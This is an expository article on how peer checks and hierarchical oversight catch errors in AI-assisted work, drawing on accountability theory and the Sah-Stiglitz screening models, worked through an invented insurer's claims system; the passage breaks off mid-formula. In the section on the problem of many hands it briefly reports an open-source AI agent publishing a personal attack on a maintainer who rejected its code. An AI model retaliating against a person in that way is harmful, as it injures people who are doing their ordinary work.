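# Peer Checks and Hierarchical Oversight of AI in Organisations

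## Accountability and error in an organisation that uses AI

Peer checks and hierarchical oversight are two ways for an organisation to catch errors in work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to produce. In a peer check, someone of comparable standing who did not do the work examines it. In hierarchical oversight, the examiner is a manager, a board or a regulator with formal authority over the people who did it. Scholars of government use *horizontal* accountability to mean answering to an equal and *vertical* accountability to mean answering to a superior. Hospitals, banks and software firms relied on both long before AI, usually in combination. How they combine them matters more now because one AI system can draft, rank or recommend for a whole department, and one fault can recur in every case it handles.

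### What accountability means

Politicians and managers often use "accountability" loosely, as a word for good conduct in general. Much of the research on AI has taken over a narrower meaning from a Dutch professor of public administration, Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He treats accountability as a relationship, which exists when seven things hold:

1. there is an *actor* (a person or an organisation) and a *forum* to which it answers;
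2. the actor has an obligation to come forward;
3. it must explain and justify, which is more than supplying data;
4. the thing it explains is its own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

Scholars dispute whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that without any possible sanction, the actor is merely handing over information. He uses the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. A consequence can be a fine, a damaged reputation, a reward or a veto, and someone other than the forum may impose it. This definition leaves room for peers, who cannot discipline a colleague but can refuse to sign a file.

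Transparency is one of several things that people mistake for accountability. A company can publish everything about its AI system without any particular body being obliged to read it or ask about it. Bovens therefore treats openness as only a precondition for accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that explainable algorithms are likewise necessary but not sufficient. The ethicist Deborah Johnson goes further and argues that the debate about algorithms has focused on their opacity and neglected the social practice of actors, forums and shared norms around them.

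Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and incentives, none of which requires anyone to give an explanation. For example, a payment limit built into office software restricts how much a clerk can pay out, but it doesn't require anyone to justify anything.

Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability, and Bovens notes that languages including French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent for the English pair of words. A workable distinction is that responsibility is a duty someone holds, while accountability begins when someone else can ask how they carried it out. A person can be responsible for a task for years without ever being asked about it.

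An AI system cannot fill the actor's place in this relationship. It can produce reasons for its output, but nobody can sue it, fine it or make it regret anything. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a permanent feature of such systems that better engineering will not remove. One practitioner it quotes compares the situation to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner. So for every AI-assisted decision (one where a system supplies a recommendation, a draft or an action), the question is which person or organisation answers for the result.

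Bovens calls accountability retrospective, meaning that the actor accounts for what it has already done, but many checks on AI happen while someone can still stop the decision. His own examples make this contrast less sharp. He describes ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they travel to a European council, and he lists the power to block a decision among the consequences an actor can face. On that reading, an advance check counts as accountability if the person who prepared the work has to explain it and the checker can question and refuse it, but not if the checker only glances at the work and clicks to approve it.

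Organisations need to check decisions both before and after they take effect. Only the earlier check can prevent a wrong decision from hurting someone. The later check can use information that did not exist beforehand, such as complaints and totals over many months, and Bovens gives learning from past failures as one of the main purposes of accountability. People who expect to be questioned later also tend to adjust what they do now.

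### An invented insurer

The insurer in this example and all figures about it are invented. It receives 10,000 household claims a month. An AI system bought from an outside developer reads each claim and recommends payment, part payment or refusal. Twenty claims handlers make the final decisions, about 25 a day each.

GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* lists claims management among the insurance operations that AI is already reshaping. The *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems. Its headings include record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) welcomed the clearer statement of who is responsible for what, singling out the accountability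 of the insurer's top governing body and the role of actuaries in overseeing AI within their remit.

For example, a pipe bursts under an insurance customer's kitchen floor. She sends photographs and a plumber's invoice for €4,200, on which the plumber has noted some surface corrosion. Her policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks. The AI system classes the damage as gradual because the invoice mentions corrosion, and recommends refusal with a one-line reason. The handler accepts the recommendation, and the insurer sends her a refusal letter.

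In this case the system misread the invoice, but a mistake could have entered at almost any step. The customer might have typed the wrong date, somebody at the insurer might have loaded last year's policy wording, or the developer might have shipped an update that changed how the system treats rust. A handler can also overturn a correct recommendation. Each of these parties has a different view of the claim.

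| Who | What they normally see | What they are placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | The recommendation and its reason; the documents, if she opens them | An invoice that contradicts the reason |
| Colleague | The same file, when the handler asks for a second look | The handler's own slip, or a misread document |
| Manager | Large claims, turnaround times, a monthly sample of 100 files | A handler who accepts everything |
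| Risk team | Monthly totals by cause and outcome | A jump in refusals for one cause |
| Internal audit | Procedures, logs and old files, about once a year | A check that exists only on paper |
| Board | A few pages each quarter | A trend that someone chose to report |
| Regulator | The insurer's reports, complaints, documents it requests | The same harm at several insurers |

The customer is missing from the table, though she knows better than anyone that the pipe burst on a Tuesday afternoon. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes adding people like her to Bovens's pair as a third party, the public, and examines the barriers they face in demanding changes. For this customer, the barrier may simply be that she believes the one line of reasons in the insurer's letter.

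### One-off errors and systematic faults

If a smudge on a different invoice led the system to read €4,200 as €1,200, that would be a one-off error. One customer would lose €3,000, and the next invoice would be fine. The corrosion mistake is systematic because the system will refuse every burst-pipe claim in which the plumber mentions rust. Suppose there are 200 such claims a month.

A check that suits one kind of error can be nearly useless against the other. A handler who opens the smudged invoice will see the right sum at once, but someone who works from monthly totals will never notice the mistake, because a single claim changes the insurer's figures by a hundredth of a percentage point.

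The positions reverse with the corrosion fault. Each handler meets about ten such refusals a month, one every second working day, and each looks plausible on its own. The manager's random sample of 100 files will contain two of these refusals on average, and in roughly 13% of months it will contain none. The risk team can see without opening a file that refusals for water damage have risen from 60 a month to 260, but only if it has figures from before the fault began and breaks them down by cause. Plenty of real organisations would have neither the earlier figures nor the breakdown.

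Peers can catch systematic errors as well as one-off ones, sometimes before their superiors do. Two handlers who compare notes over lunch may spot the corrosion pattern weeks before the risk team does, but they can't fix it. A handler can correct the file in front of her, but changing the system requires authority over its settings or over the contract with the developer, and reopening six months of refusals (1,200 claims) requires authority over money. An organisation can easily give the ability to notice faults and the authority to correct them to different people who never speak to each other.

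### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

Signal detection is a standard way for psychologists to describe how someone searches uncertain material for signs of trouble. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to describe monitoring AI systems. A checker can go wrong by letting an error through, called a *miss*, or by flagging correct work, called a *false alarm*.

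Suppose that 300 of the insurer's 10,000 recommendations for the month are wrong: the 200 corrosion refusals and 100 one-off errors. The handlers catch 60 of the one-off errors and 20 of the corrosion refusals, so they miss 220 of the 300, or 73%. They miss 40% of the one-off errors but 90% of the corrosion refusals, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how well a check works. The handlers also question 291 of the 9,700 correct recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 3%. Even at that low rate, only 80 of their 371 objections are justified, or about one in five.

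If the manager tells the handlers to be more suspicious, they will miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, and more customers with good claims will wait for their money. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the handlers need to get better at distinguishing the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats detecting relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring and lists what impairs detection: badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training. Showing the plumber's full sentence beside the system's one-line reason would probably help the burst-pipe customer more than telling the handlers to take care.

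One cause of missed errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of a warning, with too little scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, describes two forms. People act on incorrect advice, as the handler did with the burst pipe. They also overlook problems that the system fails to flag, as she would if she paid on a forged invoice because no fraud warning appeared. The older evidence comes from aviation and from monitoring tasks with automation that was not AI, and newer studies find the bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so it does not justify discounting all human checks by a fixed amount.

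Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines, requires providers of high-risk systems to deliver them in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The duty is limited to awareness, so it does not give a handler with 25 claims to finish by five o'clock more time to check them.

### Many hands and many eyes

Suppose the corrosion fault is discovered and the regulator asks who caused it. The developer trained the system on old claims. Someone in purchasing, who has since left, accepted it after a trial that included few burst pipes. A manager set the daily targets, and twenty handlers clicked "accept". Bovens calls this *the problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for it, or to what extent. He describes four strategies that a forum can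 use to get round it.

- **Corporate:** hold the organisation itself to account. The regulator fines the insurer and need not establish who did what.
- **Hierarchical:** call the person at the top, who takes the blame outside and then questions subordinates down the chain.
- **Collective:** hold any member answerable for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to justify except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.
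- **Individual:** judge each person by their actual contribution, as a medical disciplinary tribunal does with a doctor.

Bovens considers the individual strategy the most morally adequate, but it is also the one that AI makes hardest to apply. It requires working out what each person contributed, and here part of the chain runs through a system the insurer may not understand and a supplier it does not control. Nguyen and colleagues, who coded 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, found diffusion of responsibility between organisations about as prominent as diffusion within them. Their extreme case involves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After a volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The insurer is easier to identify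 because it is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and it can always be held accountable under the corporate strategy.

Inside the insurer, the more likely failure is that the wrong person has to answer for a decision. In the finance cases of *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs around workplace AI, the system had authority over the consequential decision and employees had to explain it to customers. Under Bovens's fourth element, this distorts accountability because the employee is justifying conduct that was not her own. Nguyen and colleagues use the term *nominal responsibility* for a related arrangement, in which someone is responsible on paper but has no power to intervene. The idea rests on only a handful of passages in their material, but the claims handler could plausibly end up in that position if overturning a recommendation required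 a form, a reason and a manager's approval, while accepting one required only a click.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that teams carry out much of the oversight that policy papers assign to a lone "human in the loop". Hospitals partly solve the problem of assigning responsibility within a team. In the English and Welsh health service, each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, while the other professionals remain liable for their own part. Morgan and colleagues also note that junior staff may hesitate to tell a senior colleague what they know, which weakens the arrangement.

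*The problem of many eyes* is the reverse, in which one actor answers to several forums that each judge by their own standard. Bovens developed the idea for public bodies that answer to parliaments, courts, auditors and professional associations. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that forums do not necessarily coordinate, so their demands can duplicate or contradict one another. At the insurer, the manager looks at how quickly the handler closes files, internal audit wants a recorded reason for each decision, and the regulator cares whether customers got what their policies promised. If reading every document takes 15 minutes a claim, 25 claims take more than six hours, which leaves little of the day for letters and telephone calls. A handler who reads everything will therefore be too slow for her manager. If she reads less to keep up, she can satisfy both her manager and the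 auditors, with a reason recorded on every file, and still wrongly refuse the burst-pipe claim.

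## What makes a check horizontal or vertical

The insurer's claims handler answers to her manager and also shows awkward files to the colleague at the next desk. Most people would call the manager's check vertical and the colleague's horizontal, but political scientists, public administration scholars and lawyers use the two words for different things. A reader who moves between these fields can easily mistake a finding about courts and presidents for one about colleagues.

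### Rival meanings

Many political scientists follow Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between vertical and horizontal accountability. His *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998) is about countries, including most of Latin America, that held free elections but had few other restraints on their governments. *Vertical* accountability covers what citizens do to their rulers, such as voting them out or denouncing them in the press. *Horizontal* accountability happens inside the state, where some agencies have the legal power to act against the unlawful conduct of others, and are willing and able to use it. These agencies include courts, legislatures, audit offices and ombudsmen, and their actions range from routine oversight to criminal sanctions and impeachment.

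These forums can be formidable, but O'Donnell thinks they seldom succeed alone. An audit office may stir up public opinion, but in a major case it usually needs a court, or a legislature prepared to impeach, to act on its findings. Legal powers also have little effect where nobody respects them. Over many years, O'Donnell talked to officials who thought it was common sense that informal rules override formal ones, and he did not think these officials were dishonest. His usage is still current. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) adopts it for indices that cover 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016.

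Bovens classifies accountability by why the actor gives an account. It is vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor, as a minister does over an executive agency. Accountability to courts is also vertical because, although they are not the agency's superiors, the law lets them compel an answer. Horizontal accountability involves no hierarchy and usually no formal duty to give an account. An agency that explains itself to its clients does so voluntarily or because it feels it ought to. Bovens adds diagonal accountability for the cases in between. Most audit offices, inspectorates and ombudsmen cannot command the organisations they examine, but they report to a minister or a parliament that can, and that connection gives them influence.

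In *Accountability in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Thomas Schillemans, a colleague of Bovens at Utrecht, similarly requires a horizontal forum to be independent of both the actor and the actor's superior. He notes that an executive agency's accountability to parliament is horizontal in O'Donnell's scheme but vertical in his own.

Lawyers use the terms in a third sense, to describe how many sectors a regulation covers rather than who answers to whom. A "horizontal" regulation covers every sector, as the EU's AI Act largely does, while a "vertical" one covers a single sector, such as insurance or medical devices. So an authority that enforces a horizontal regulation against a company exercises vertical accountability.

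From here on, *horizontal* has the meaning that Bovens and Schillemans share, which is more useful for organisations that use AI. O'Donnell's vertical accountability depends on voters, which a claims department doesn't have. His horizontal category would also group any powerful internal watchdog with an ordinary colleague, although organisations usually need to decide whether the person checking should have authority over the person checked.

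This choice leaves some cases unclear. Lührmann and colleagues use "diagonal" for the media and civil society, which Bovens would mostly count as horizontal or political forums. Many Dutch agencies also have a board of commissioners, made up of experienced outsiders, that can approve budgets and dismiss the management. Schillemans classes these boards as horizontal because they stand outside the chain of command between agency and ministry, but they look vertical under Bovens's test of whether the forum formally holds power over the actor. This matters for reading Schillemans's evidence, because some of his "horizontal" forums had more formal power than a colleague has.

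### Four features that can come apart

The word "vertical" tends to suggest a boss who can give orders, can punish, is at some distance from the work and takes no part in it, but these four features are separate.

*Authority over the actor* means being able to give orders, assign work or decide on someone's promotion. *Power to impose consequences* is wider, and includes blocking a decision or publishing a damaging report. *Closeness to the work* is how much of the work the checker sees and understands. The colleague who opens the plumber's invoice is closer to it than the board member who reads a quarterly summary. *Independence* means the checker neither depends on the actor nor shares the actor's stake in the result.

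A doctor who appears before a professional disciplinary committee is judged by other doctors, who understand the work and can impose penalties. Bovens classes this relationship as vertical even though the committee members are the doctor's peers by training. An ombudsman may be very independent but have no power to punish. The insurer's manager has authority over the handler but isn't very independent, since her own bosses judge her on how fast the team closes files.

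Authority alone determines whether a check is horizontal or vertical. Whether the check catches anything probably depends at least as much on the other three features, so the table records each feature separately for six checks that people classify differently. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a single clause in a contract or company policy can change them.

| Check | Authority over the actor | Consequences | Closeness to the work | Independence | Type |
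|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer approves a colleague's code | None, unless she manages him | Can block the change | High | Low: same team, same deadline | Horizontal |
| Model validation team | None | Can object, and sometimes block | Fairly high | Moderate: separate team, same employer | Diagonal |
| Internal audit | None | Reports to the board | Low | High for an internal body | Diagonal |
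| Rival firm tests one's model | None | Bad publicity | Limited to what it can test from outside | Separate, but with a commercial interest | Horizontal |
| Outside evaluator without powers | None | Bad publicity, if it may publish | Depends on access | Depends on who pays | Horizontal, or diagonal if it reports to a regulator |
| AI reviewer | None of its own | Whatever its owner sets up | High for the text, low for the background | Low if it shares a model with the author | A tool of some other forum |

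Software teams often require a second engineer to approve a change before it goes into the product. If the approver cannot assign her colleague's work and has no say over his pay, the check is horizontal, even if she is more senior and can block the change. If she is his line manager, her approval is a *sign-off*, meaning approval by a superior without which the work may not proceed. The software will probably record the two approvals identically, so anyone who studies approval logs has to find out who reports to whom.

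A strict reader of Bovens could object that a formal veto is already formal power over the actor. The objection has some force, and the difference between horizontal and vertical checks is a matter of degree. A check is more vertical if one particular person must approve everything the engineer writes, and more horizontal if the engineer can take a rejected change to any of ten other reviewers.

**Model validation and internal audit.** A validation team tests a model that another team has built or bought, usually before it goes into use. At the insurer, it might run the claims system on several hundred old burst-pipe files and compare the recommendations with what experienced handlers had decided. It can't order the purchasing team to choose another supplier, but it can tell an executive who can. Internal audit is in the same position one level up, with the board as its audience. Both are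 diagonal, and they differ mainly in closeness. The validators might find the corrosion fault itself, while the auditors are more likely to find that nobody ran the validation. (Both belong to what risk managers call the *three lines*, a standard division of duties between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal audit.)

**Rivals and outside evaluators.** A rival developer that tests a company's model has no authority over the company, so the check is horizontal. It may still fall short of accountability, because the company can read the rival's findings without justifying itself to anyone. The same is true when a company hires an evaluator and may keep the report private. If the contract allows the evaluator to publish, the company risks damage to its reputation. If a regulator receives the report, the relationship becomes diagonal, even though the tests are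 the same.

Organisations can also use one AI system to check the output of another, or of a person. If the reviewing system passes something it should have stopped, a person or the organisation still has to explain why they relied on it. An automatic block is therefore better understood as control, like the payment limit in the insurer's office software, than as a check by a peer. This is so even though the system arguably meets the definition of a forum, since it can generate questions, return a verdict and, if its owner sets it up that way, stop the work. The system supports a horizontal check if it sends its objections to a colleague, and a vertical one if it sends them to the manager.

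### Whether peers can hold anyone to account

Some scholars would reject the whole idea of horizontal accountability, on the ground that equals cannot punish each other. The argument goes like this:

1. An actor is accountable to a forum only if the actor may face consequences.
2. A peer has no authority over the actor.
3. Someone who has no authority over the actor cannot make the actor face consequences.
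4. Therefore, nobody is accountable to a peer.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. In a related dispute about the state, Crisp, Moreno and Shugart, in *The accountability deficit in Latin America*, describe dealings between branches of government as "horizontal exchange" between agents who each answer to the citizens. They consider special oversight agencies a poor substitute when that accountability fails.

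Some scholars drop premise 1 because they think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. A milder view divides accountability into parts. Lührmann and colleagues separate *answerability*, the duty to inform and explain, from *enforcement*, and note that some institutions supply only one of the two. Journalists, for example, can expose misconduct but cannot impose a penalty. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that a detailed account need not lead to a serious debate or a credible threat of sanctions. A good code review might well involve an hour of hard questions and almost no threat of sanctions. But dropping premise 1 entirely would make even a casual chat between colleagues count as accountability, and the term would no longer be useful.

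Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 3 is the weak one, because peers have at least three ways of making consequences happen.

**Reputation.** Schillemans cites the idea of a hierarchy of sanctions, from shaming at the bottom to closing the organisation down at the top. A forum near the bottom can still hurt an actor if people respect it and its opinion reaches an audience the actor cares about. An engineer who privately tells a colleague that his code is a mess does him very little harm, because nobody else hears it. Colleagues also swap roles, which outside committees don't. If he will review her work next week, she has a reason to go easy on his.

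Bovens counts a blocked decision as a consequence, so when a reviewer keeps an engineer's change out of the product, the engineer has faced one. A critic could object that this is still hierarchy, and would be partly right, because management gave the reviewer her veto and can take it away. But management does not tell her how to use it on a given change, and it is her judgement that the engineer has to satisfy.

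**Escalation.** Bovens describes audit offices that expose waste but cannot stop it. Parliament then puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. Similarly, a claims handler who notices a colleague accepting every recommendation can tell their manager. If the handler merely passes on what she saw, the colleague seems to be accountable to the manager, with the handler as an informant. That description is less convincing if the colleague first has to explain the files to her and she decides whether the explanation is good enough, because she will then settle most cases herself.

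So the argument fails as a claim about peers in general, but some peer checks are indeed not accountability. If the actor can ignore the checker without consequence, and nobody else will ever hear of it, the checker is giving advice. Advice can still be useful, and a colleague pointing out the word "burst" on the invoice would have saved the customer's €4,200. Nor is more power to punish always an improvement. Schillemans repeats the criminologist John Braithwaite's warning that heavy sanctions can backfire by making people defensive. A handler who expects a reprimand for every mistake has a good reason not to show her colleague the awkward files.

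### The Dutch agencies

The most detailed evidence on how the two kinds of accountability work together comes from the Netherlands. In the 1990s the Dutch government moved many public tasks, including student grants, the land registry and air traffic control, to agencies at arm's length from ministers. Ministers lost some of their control, and new forums appeared that were meant to make up for it. Schillemans examined 82 of these agencies and found 60 such arrangements.

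| Forum | Number found | Who is on it | Formal power over the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of stakeholders | 16 | Groups that represent clients, sometimes clients themselves | Limited |
| Board of commissioners | 14 | Experienced outsiders | Usually strong: budgets, tariffs, dismissal of managers |
| Ombudsman or complaints office | 14 | An independent complaints handler | Limited |
| Evaluation committee | 11 | Independent evaluators, about every four years | Limited, but it publishes its report |
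| Board of experts | 5 | Specialists, mostly for research agencies | Limited |

He then studied 13 large agencies closely, focusing on the stakeholder boards, the commissioners and the evaluation committees. He read minutes, plans and letters to parliament, and held 90 interviews with 70 people at the agencies, on the boards and in the ministries. He counted a decision as influenced by one of these forums only if two independent respondents and a formal document all supported that conclusion. This is a reasonable guard against respondents overstating their own influence, although it cannot show what the agency would have done without the forum.

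The commissioners mostly improved management systems and relations with the ministry. The stakeholder boards changed particular services, especially letters and other communication with clients. The evaluation committees pushed agencies to be more open and responsive. The decisions Schillemans traced included easier access to telephone services, a better complaints policy, and help for clients caught between conflicting regulations. These changes were useful, but he stresses that hardly any of them altered an agency's overall policy.

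About 85% of the managers and senior staff Schillemans asked felt that accountability was part of the relationship. But it felt different from answering to the ministry, and one said there was "less of a need to defend ourselves". A director described feeling raised adrenaline when going to ministry meetings but not board meetings. The conversation at board meetings was friendly and mostly about what to do next. He argues that this is why managers learned from it, since they could discuss a problem with people who had other interests and a longer view than the politicians.

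The friendliness had a drawback that the participants did not seem to notice. Board members spent 50 to 100 hours a year on the job, relied on the agency's own support staff, and generally saw whatever documents the agency supplied. None of them found this a problem, because they were on good terms with the managers and felt sure they were getting everything they needed. Their confidence is not much reassurance, because a board in that position would have felt just as sure if the managers had been leaving something out.

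Nobody could remember a board of commissioners using its formal sanctions, although Schillemans's list of influenced decisions includes a veto on a property purchase, so they may have been used more than people recalled. Most of the other forums had no such powers, yet agencies listened to them. To explain this, Schillemans borrows a phrase from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, *the shadow of hierarchy*. Scharpf had observed that employers and unions bargain differently when they know that a minister, though absent from the talks, may have to ratify the result.

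The ministry was a silent listener of this kind in the Dutch agencies. Its officials scanned the boards' minutes for risks and said they would take a negative judgement from a board very seriously, because the agency would have tried so hard to avoid one. Evaluation reports went to ministers and into the press. The top civil servant in a ministry once tried and failed to stop a report from coming out.

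The same shadow also limited what the forums could do. One ministry more or less forced an agency into a costly property investment, although the law left that decision to the agency. The commissioners strongly opposed the investment and the agency's management agreed with them, but the ministry got its way. Another agency's boards became irrelevant during a political crisis that lasted about six months. The client councils of the two large social security agencies always had very little effect on policy, because the ministry controlled those agencies so tightly. Schillemans concludes that horizontal forums complement hierarchical control and cannot replace it. They add most where the superior can hear what they say but does not control the agency too tightly.

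Two later papers by Schillemans refine this. *Redundant Accountability* (2010) examines whether it is wasteful for an agency to explain the same conduct to a ministry, a board and an evaluation committee. In nine agencies, he found real drawbacks but also some benefits: a better chance of discovering unwanted behaviour, a smaller information gap between agency and ministry, and room for conflicting values. *Does Horizontal Accountability Work?* (2011) grades 15 horizontal arrangements and finds promising effects on learning but hardly any contribution to democratic control. Neither paper independently confirms the 2008 study, because both are by the same researcher and concern the same country's agencies. The gain in discovering unwanted behaviour may also be limited, because the boards and the ministry often read the same documents and could all miss a fault that the agency left out.

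### When the forums disagree

Heads of public agencies are familiar with the position of the handler whose manager wants speed while the auditors want written reasons. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed agency heads in seven countries and received 496 complete answers, a 45% response rate. Almost everyone felt accountable to many forums at once, but only about half thought that those forums wanted different things, and few gave answers in between.

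Where the forums did conflict, ministries sent more senior people to meetings and asked for information more often. The agency heads met outside groups more often and reported working harder to understand every side of an issue. The researchers take this as a sign that conflict may improve decisions as well as complicate them. The effect is modest, with conflict accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in these behaviours after the researchers allowed for country, type of agency and task. The agency heads gave all the answers, including those about what the ministries did. The researchers also say they cannot show which way the causation runs, and a ministry that starts sending senior people to meetings might well create some of the conflict itself.

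*Incorporating Public Values Through Multiple Accountability*, a Dutch case study, supports the same conclusion. It uses observation, documents and interviews to examine how the National Health Care Institute, an independent regulator, dealt with the politically sensitive subject of emergency care quality. It finds that answering to both vertical and horizontal forums made the process less efficient but helped the Institute deal with conflicting values. However, Lührmann and colleagues acknowledge that overseers who want different things sometimes weaken each other, which leaves the actor freer than before.

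### From public agencies to firms

Schillemans makes only one brief comparison with business, likening the commissioners to the supervisory boards that oversee management in companies with a two-tier board. The mechanism ought to apply more widely, because firms also have hierarchies, and employees who know that a manager might read a reviewer's comments have a reason to take them seriously. If the Dutch pattern holds, an insurer that wants its handlers to check each other should give them a clear route to someone who can change the AI system, but should not sit in on every conversation.

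Other parts of the Dutch evidence carry over less well. Most of the boards had a legal basis, and their members did not work for the agency or the ministry. Two claims handlers usually share a boss, who can reorganise their work or abolish the second check. The evaluation committees got much of their influence from publication, whereas firms normally keep internal reviews private. Managers also tend to be much closer to their staff than a minister is to the land registry, so the crowding out that Schillemans saw in tightly controlled agencies could be common in firms.

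Colleagues have one advantage over the Dutch board members, who struggled to know enough about organisations with hundreds or thousands of employees. A claims handler already knows what a plumber's invoice looks like. But her task is quite different from that of the boards, which spent their time on plans, budgets and tariffs. Schillemans measured whether the boards influenced decisions, not how many mistakes they caught. His studies therefore give good reason to think that peers can change how an organisation works, but they don't show how many wrong refusals a second handler would stop at an insurer.

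## What a second check does to error rates

Arithmetic partly determines how many wrong refusals a second handler would stop. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) started from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, then compared how different arrangements of the same people combine those mistakes.

### One approval or two

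Suppose two reviewers judge a project independently, and each approves it with probability *p*. If the organisation requires both approvals, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If one approval is enough, the project goes ahead when the first reviewer approves it (*p*), or when the first rejects it and the second approves it ((1 − *p*) × *p*), which adds up to 2*p* − *p*². For a project with an even chance of approval from each reviewer, the two rules give 25% and 75%. Requiring both approvals therefore lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

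Sah and Stiglitz call the two-approval arrangement a *hierarchy* and the one-approval arrangement a *polyarchy*. The 1985 discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compares a hierarchy to relays wired in series and a polyarchy to relays wired in parallel. The names can mislead, because the formulas don't depend on who is senior. Sah and Stiglitz note in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) that a hierarchy with *n* levels accepts a project on the same condition as a committee of *n* members who must all agree. Two claims handlers of equal rank who must both approve a letter are therefore a "hierarchy" in this model, although the check between them is horizontal.

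Suppose the insurer's AI system gets 500 of its 10,000 recommendations wrong in a bad month. Each checker now catches 70% of the wrong ones, far more than the handlers caught earlier, and still questions 3% of the correct ones. One checker misses 30% of the errors, or 150. If two checkers must both approve, an error gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, or 45 times. The table assumes that each later checker reads only the files whose outcome is still open.

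| Arrangement | Errors missed (of 500) | Correct recommendations stopped (of 9,500) | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 150 | 285 | 10,000 |
| Two checkers, either can stop a recommendation | 45 | 561 | 19,365 |
| Two checkers, both must object to stop it | 255 | 9 | 10,635 |
| Two checkers, and a third who settles their disagreements | 108 | 25 | 20,763 |

When either checker can stop a recommendation, the second checker catches 105 more errors but also holds up 276 more correct recommendations. This requires her to read 9,365 files, which at 15 minutes a file is about 22 hours of reading for each extra error caught.

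*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) offers a way to decide whether a second approval is worth having, based on the cases on which two reviewers would disagree if both judged everything. If the organisation would rather reject all of those cases than accept them all, it should require both approvals. If it would rather accept them all, the second review has no value. At the insurer, these cases include 210 wrong recommendations and 553 correct ones, so the second approval is worthwhile, before wages, if a wrong letter costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a needless objection. Wrongly refusing someone €4,200 surely costs more than 2.6 times as much as a day's delay, but wrongly refusing €30 for a broken vase may not.

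An insurer can end up in the third row of the table without meaning to, by letting handlers accept a recommendation on their own but requiring a manager's approval to overturn one. The manager then reads only the 635 objections, and nearly all the false alarms disappear. But she also wrongly overrules the handlers on 105 of the 350 errors they caught, so the insurer misses 255 errors, compared with 150 without her review. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this is a polyarchy, because the AI system's recommendation stands if either person accepts it.

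The last row improves on a single checker in both respects. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could screen perfectly by stacking enough layers of this general kind, provided that its members do better than chance. On their account, only the cost of the reviewing prevents this. The result depends on reviewers making independent mistakes and telling each other only yes or no. The first assumption is usually too optimistic. The second underestimates colleagues, who can also point out evidence, such as the word "burst" on an invoice.

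### A test on mutual funds

For a long time nobody tested the model on a large sample, because organisations rarely keep records of the good projects they turned down. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying American mutual funds, which must regularly disclose what they own. He could therefore see which stocks a fund had bought, which it had passed over, and how both did afterwards.

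He studied 609 funds that made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters from late 2004. He used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to sort them into 324 funds with one manager, 233 whose managers decided together, and 52 whose managers each bought on their own. A purchase counted as a mistake if the stock then did worse than the average of the stocks the fund normally chose from. The opposite mistake was passing over a stock that did better than that average. He compared each fund with 100,000 portfolios drawn at random from the same stocks so that he could compare funds with one another.

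The results went in the direction the model predicts. Compared with funds whose managers had to agree, funds with independent managers bought 30 to 50% more stocks, missed fewer good ones and bought more bad ones. Funds with one manager fell in between, though they did not differ significantly from the funds that required agreement. Structure alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either kind of mistake. Csaszar expected small effects because stock prices are close to unpredictable, and he thinks the effects would be larger in other kinds of work. The differences in the two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled out, so no structure picked better stocks overall.

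The funds chose their own structures, and where Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked, Csaszar assumed that they decided together. He did allow for each fund's size, risk and type. His explanation is more convincing because structure affected what funds bought but had no measurable effect on what they sold, and managers told him that selling was semi-automatic. A voting rule can't do much where nobody deliberates, and a second approval probably can't either if the approver just clicks a button.

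The managers who had to agree were generally co-managers, so the study is evidence about peers as much as about superiors. It supports the direction of the effects, but does not show how large they would be in claims handling or how often two checkers make the same mistake.

### When both checkers miss the same error

Let *m* be the probability that a checker misses an error, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between two checkers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same cases. The probability that both miss is then

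*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

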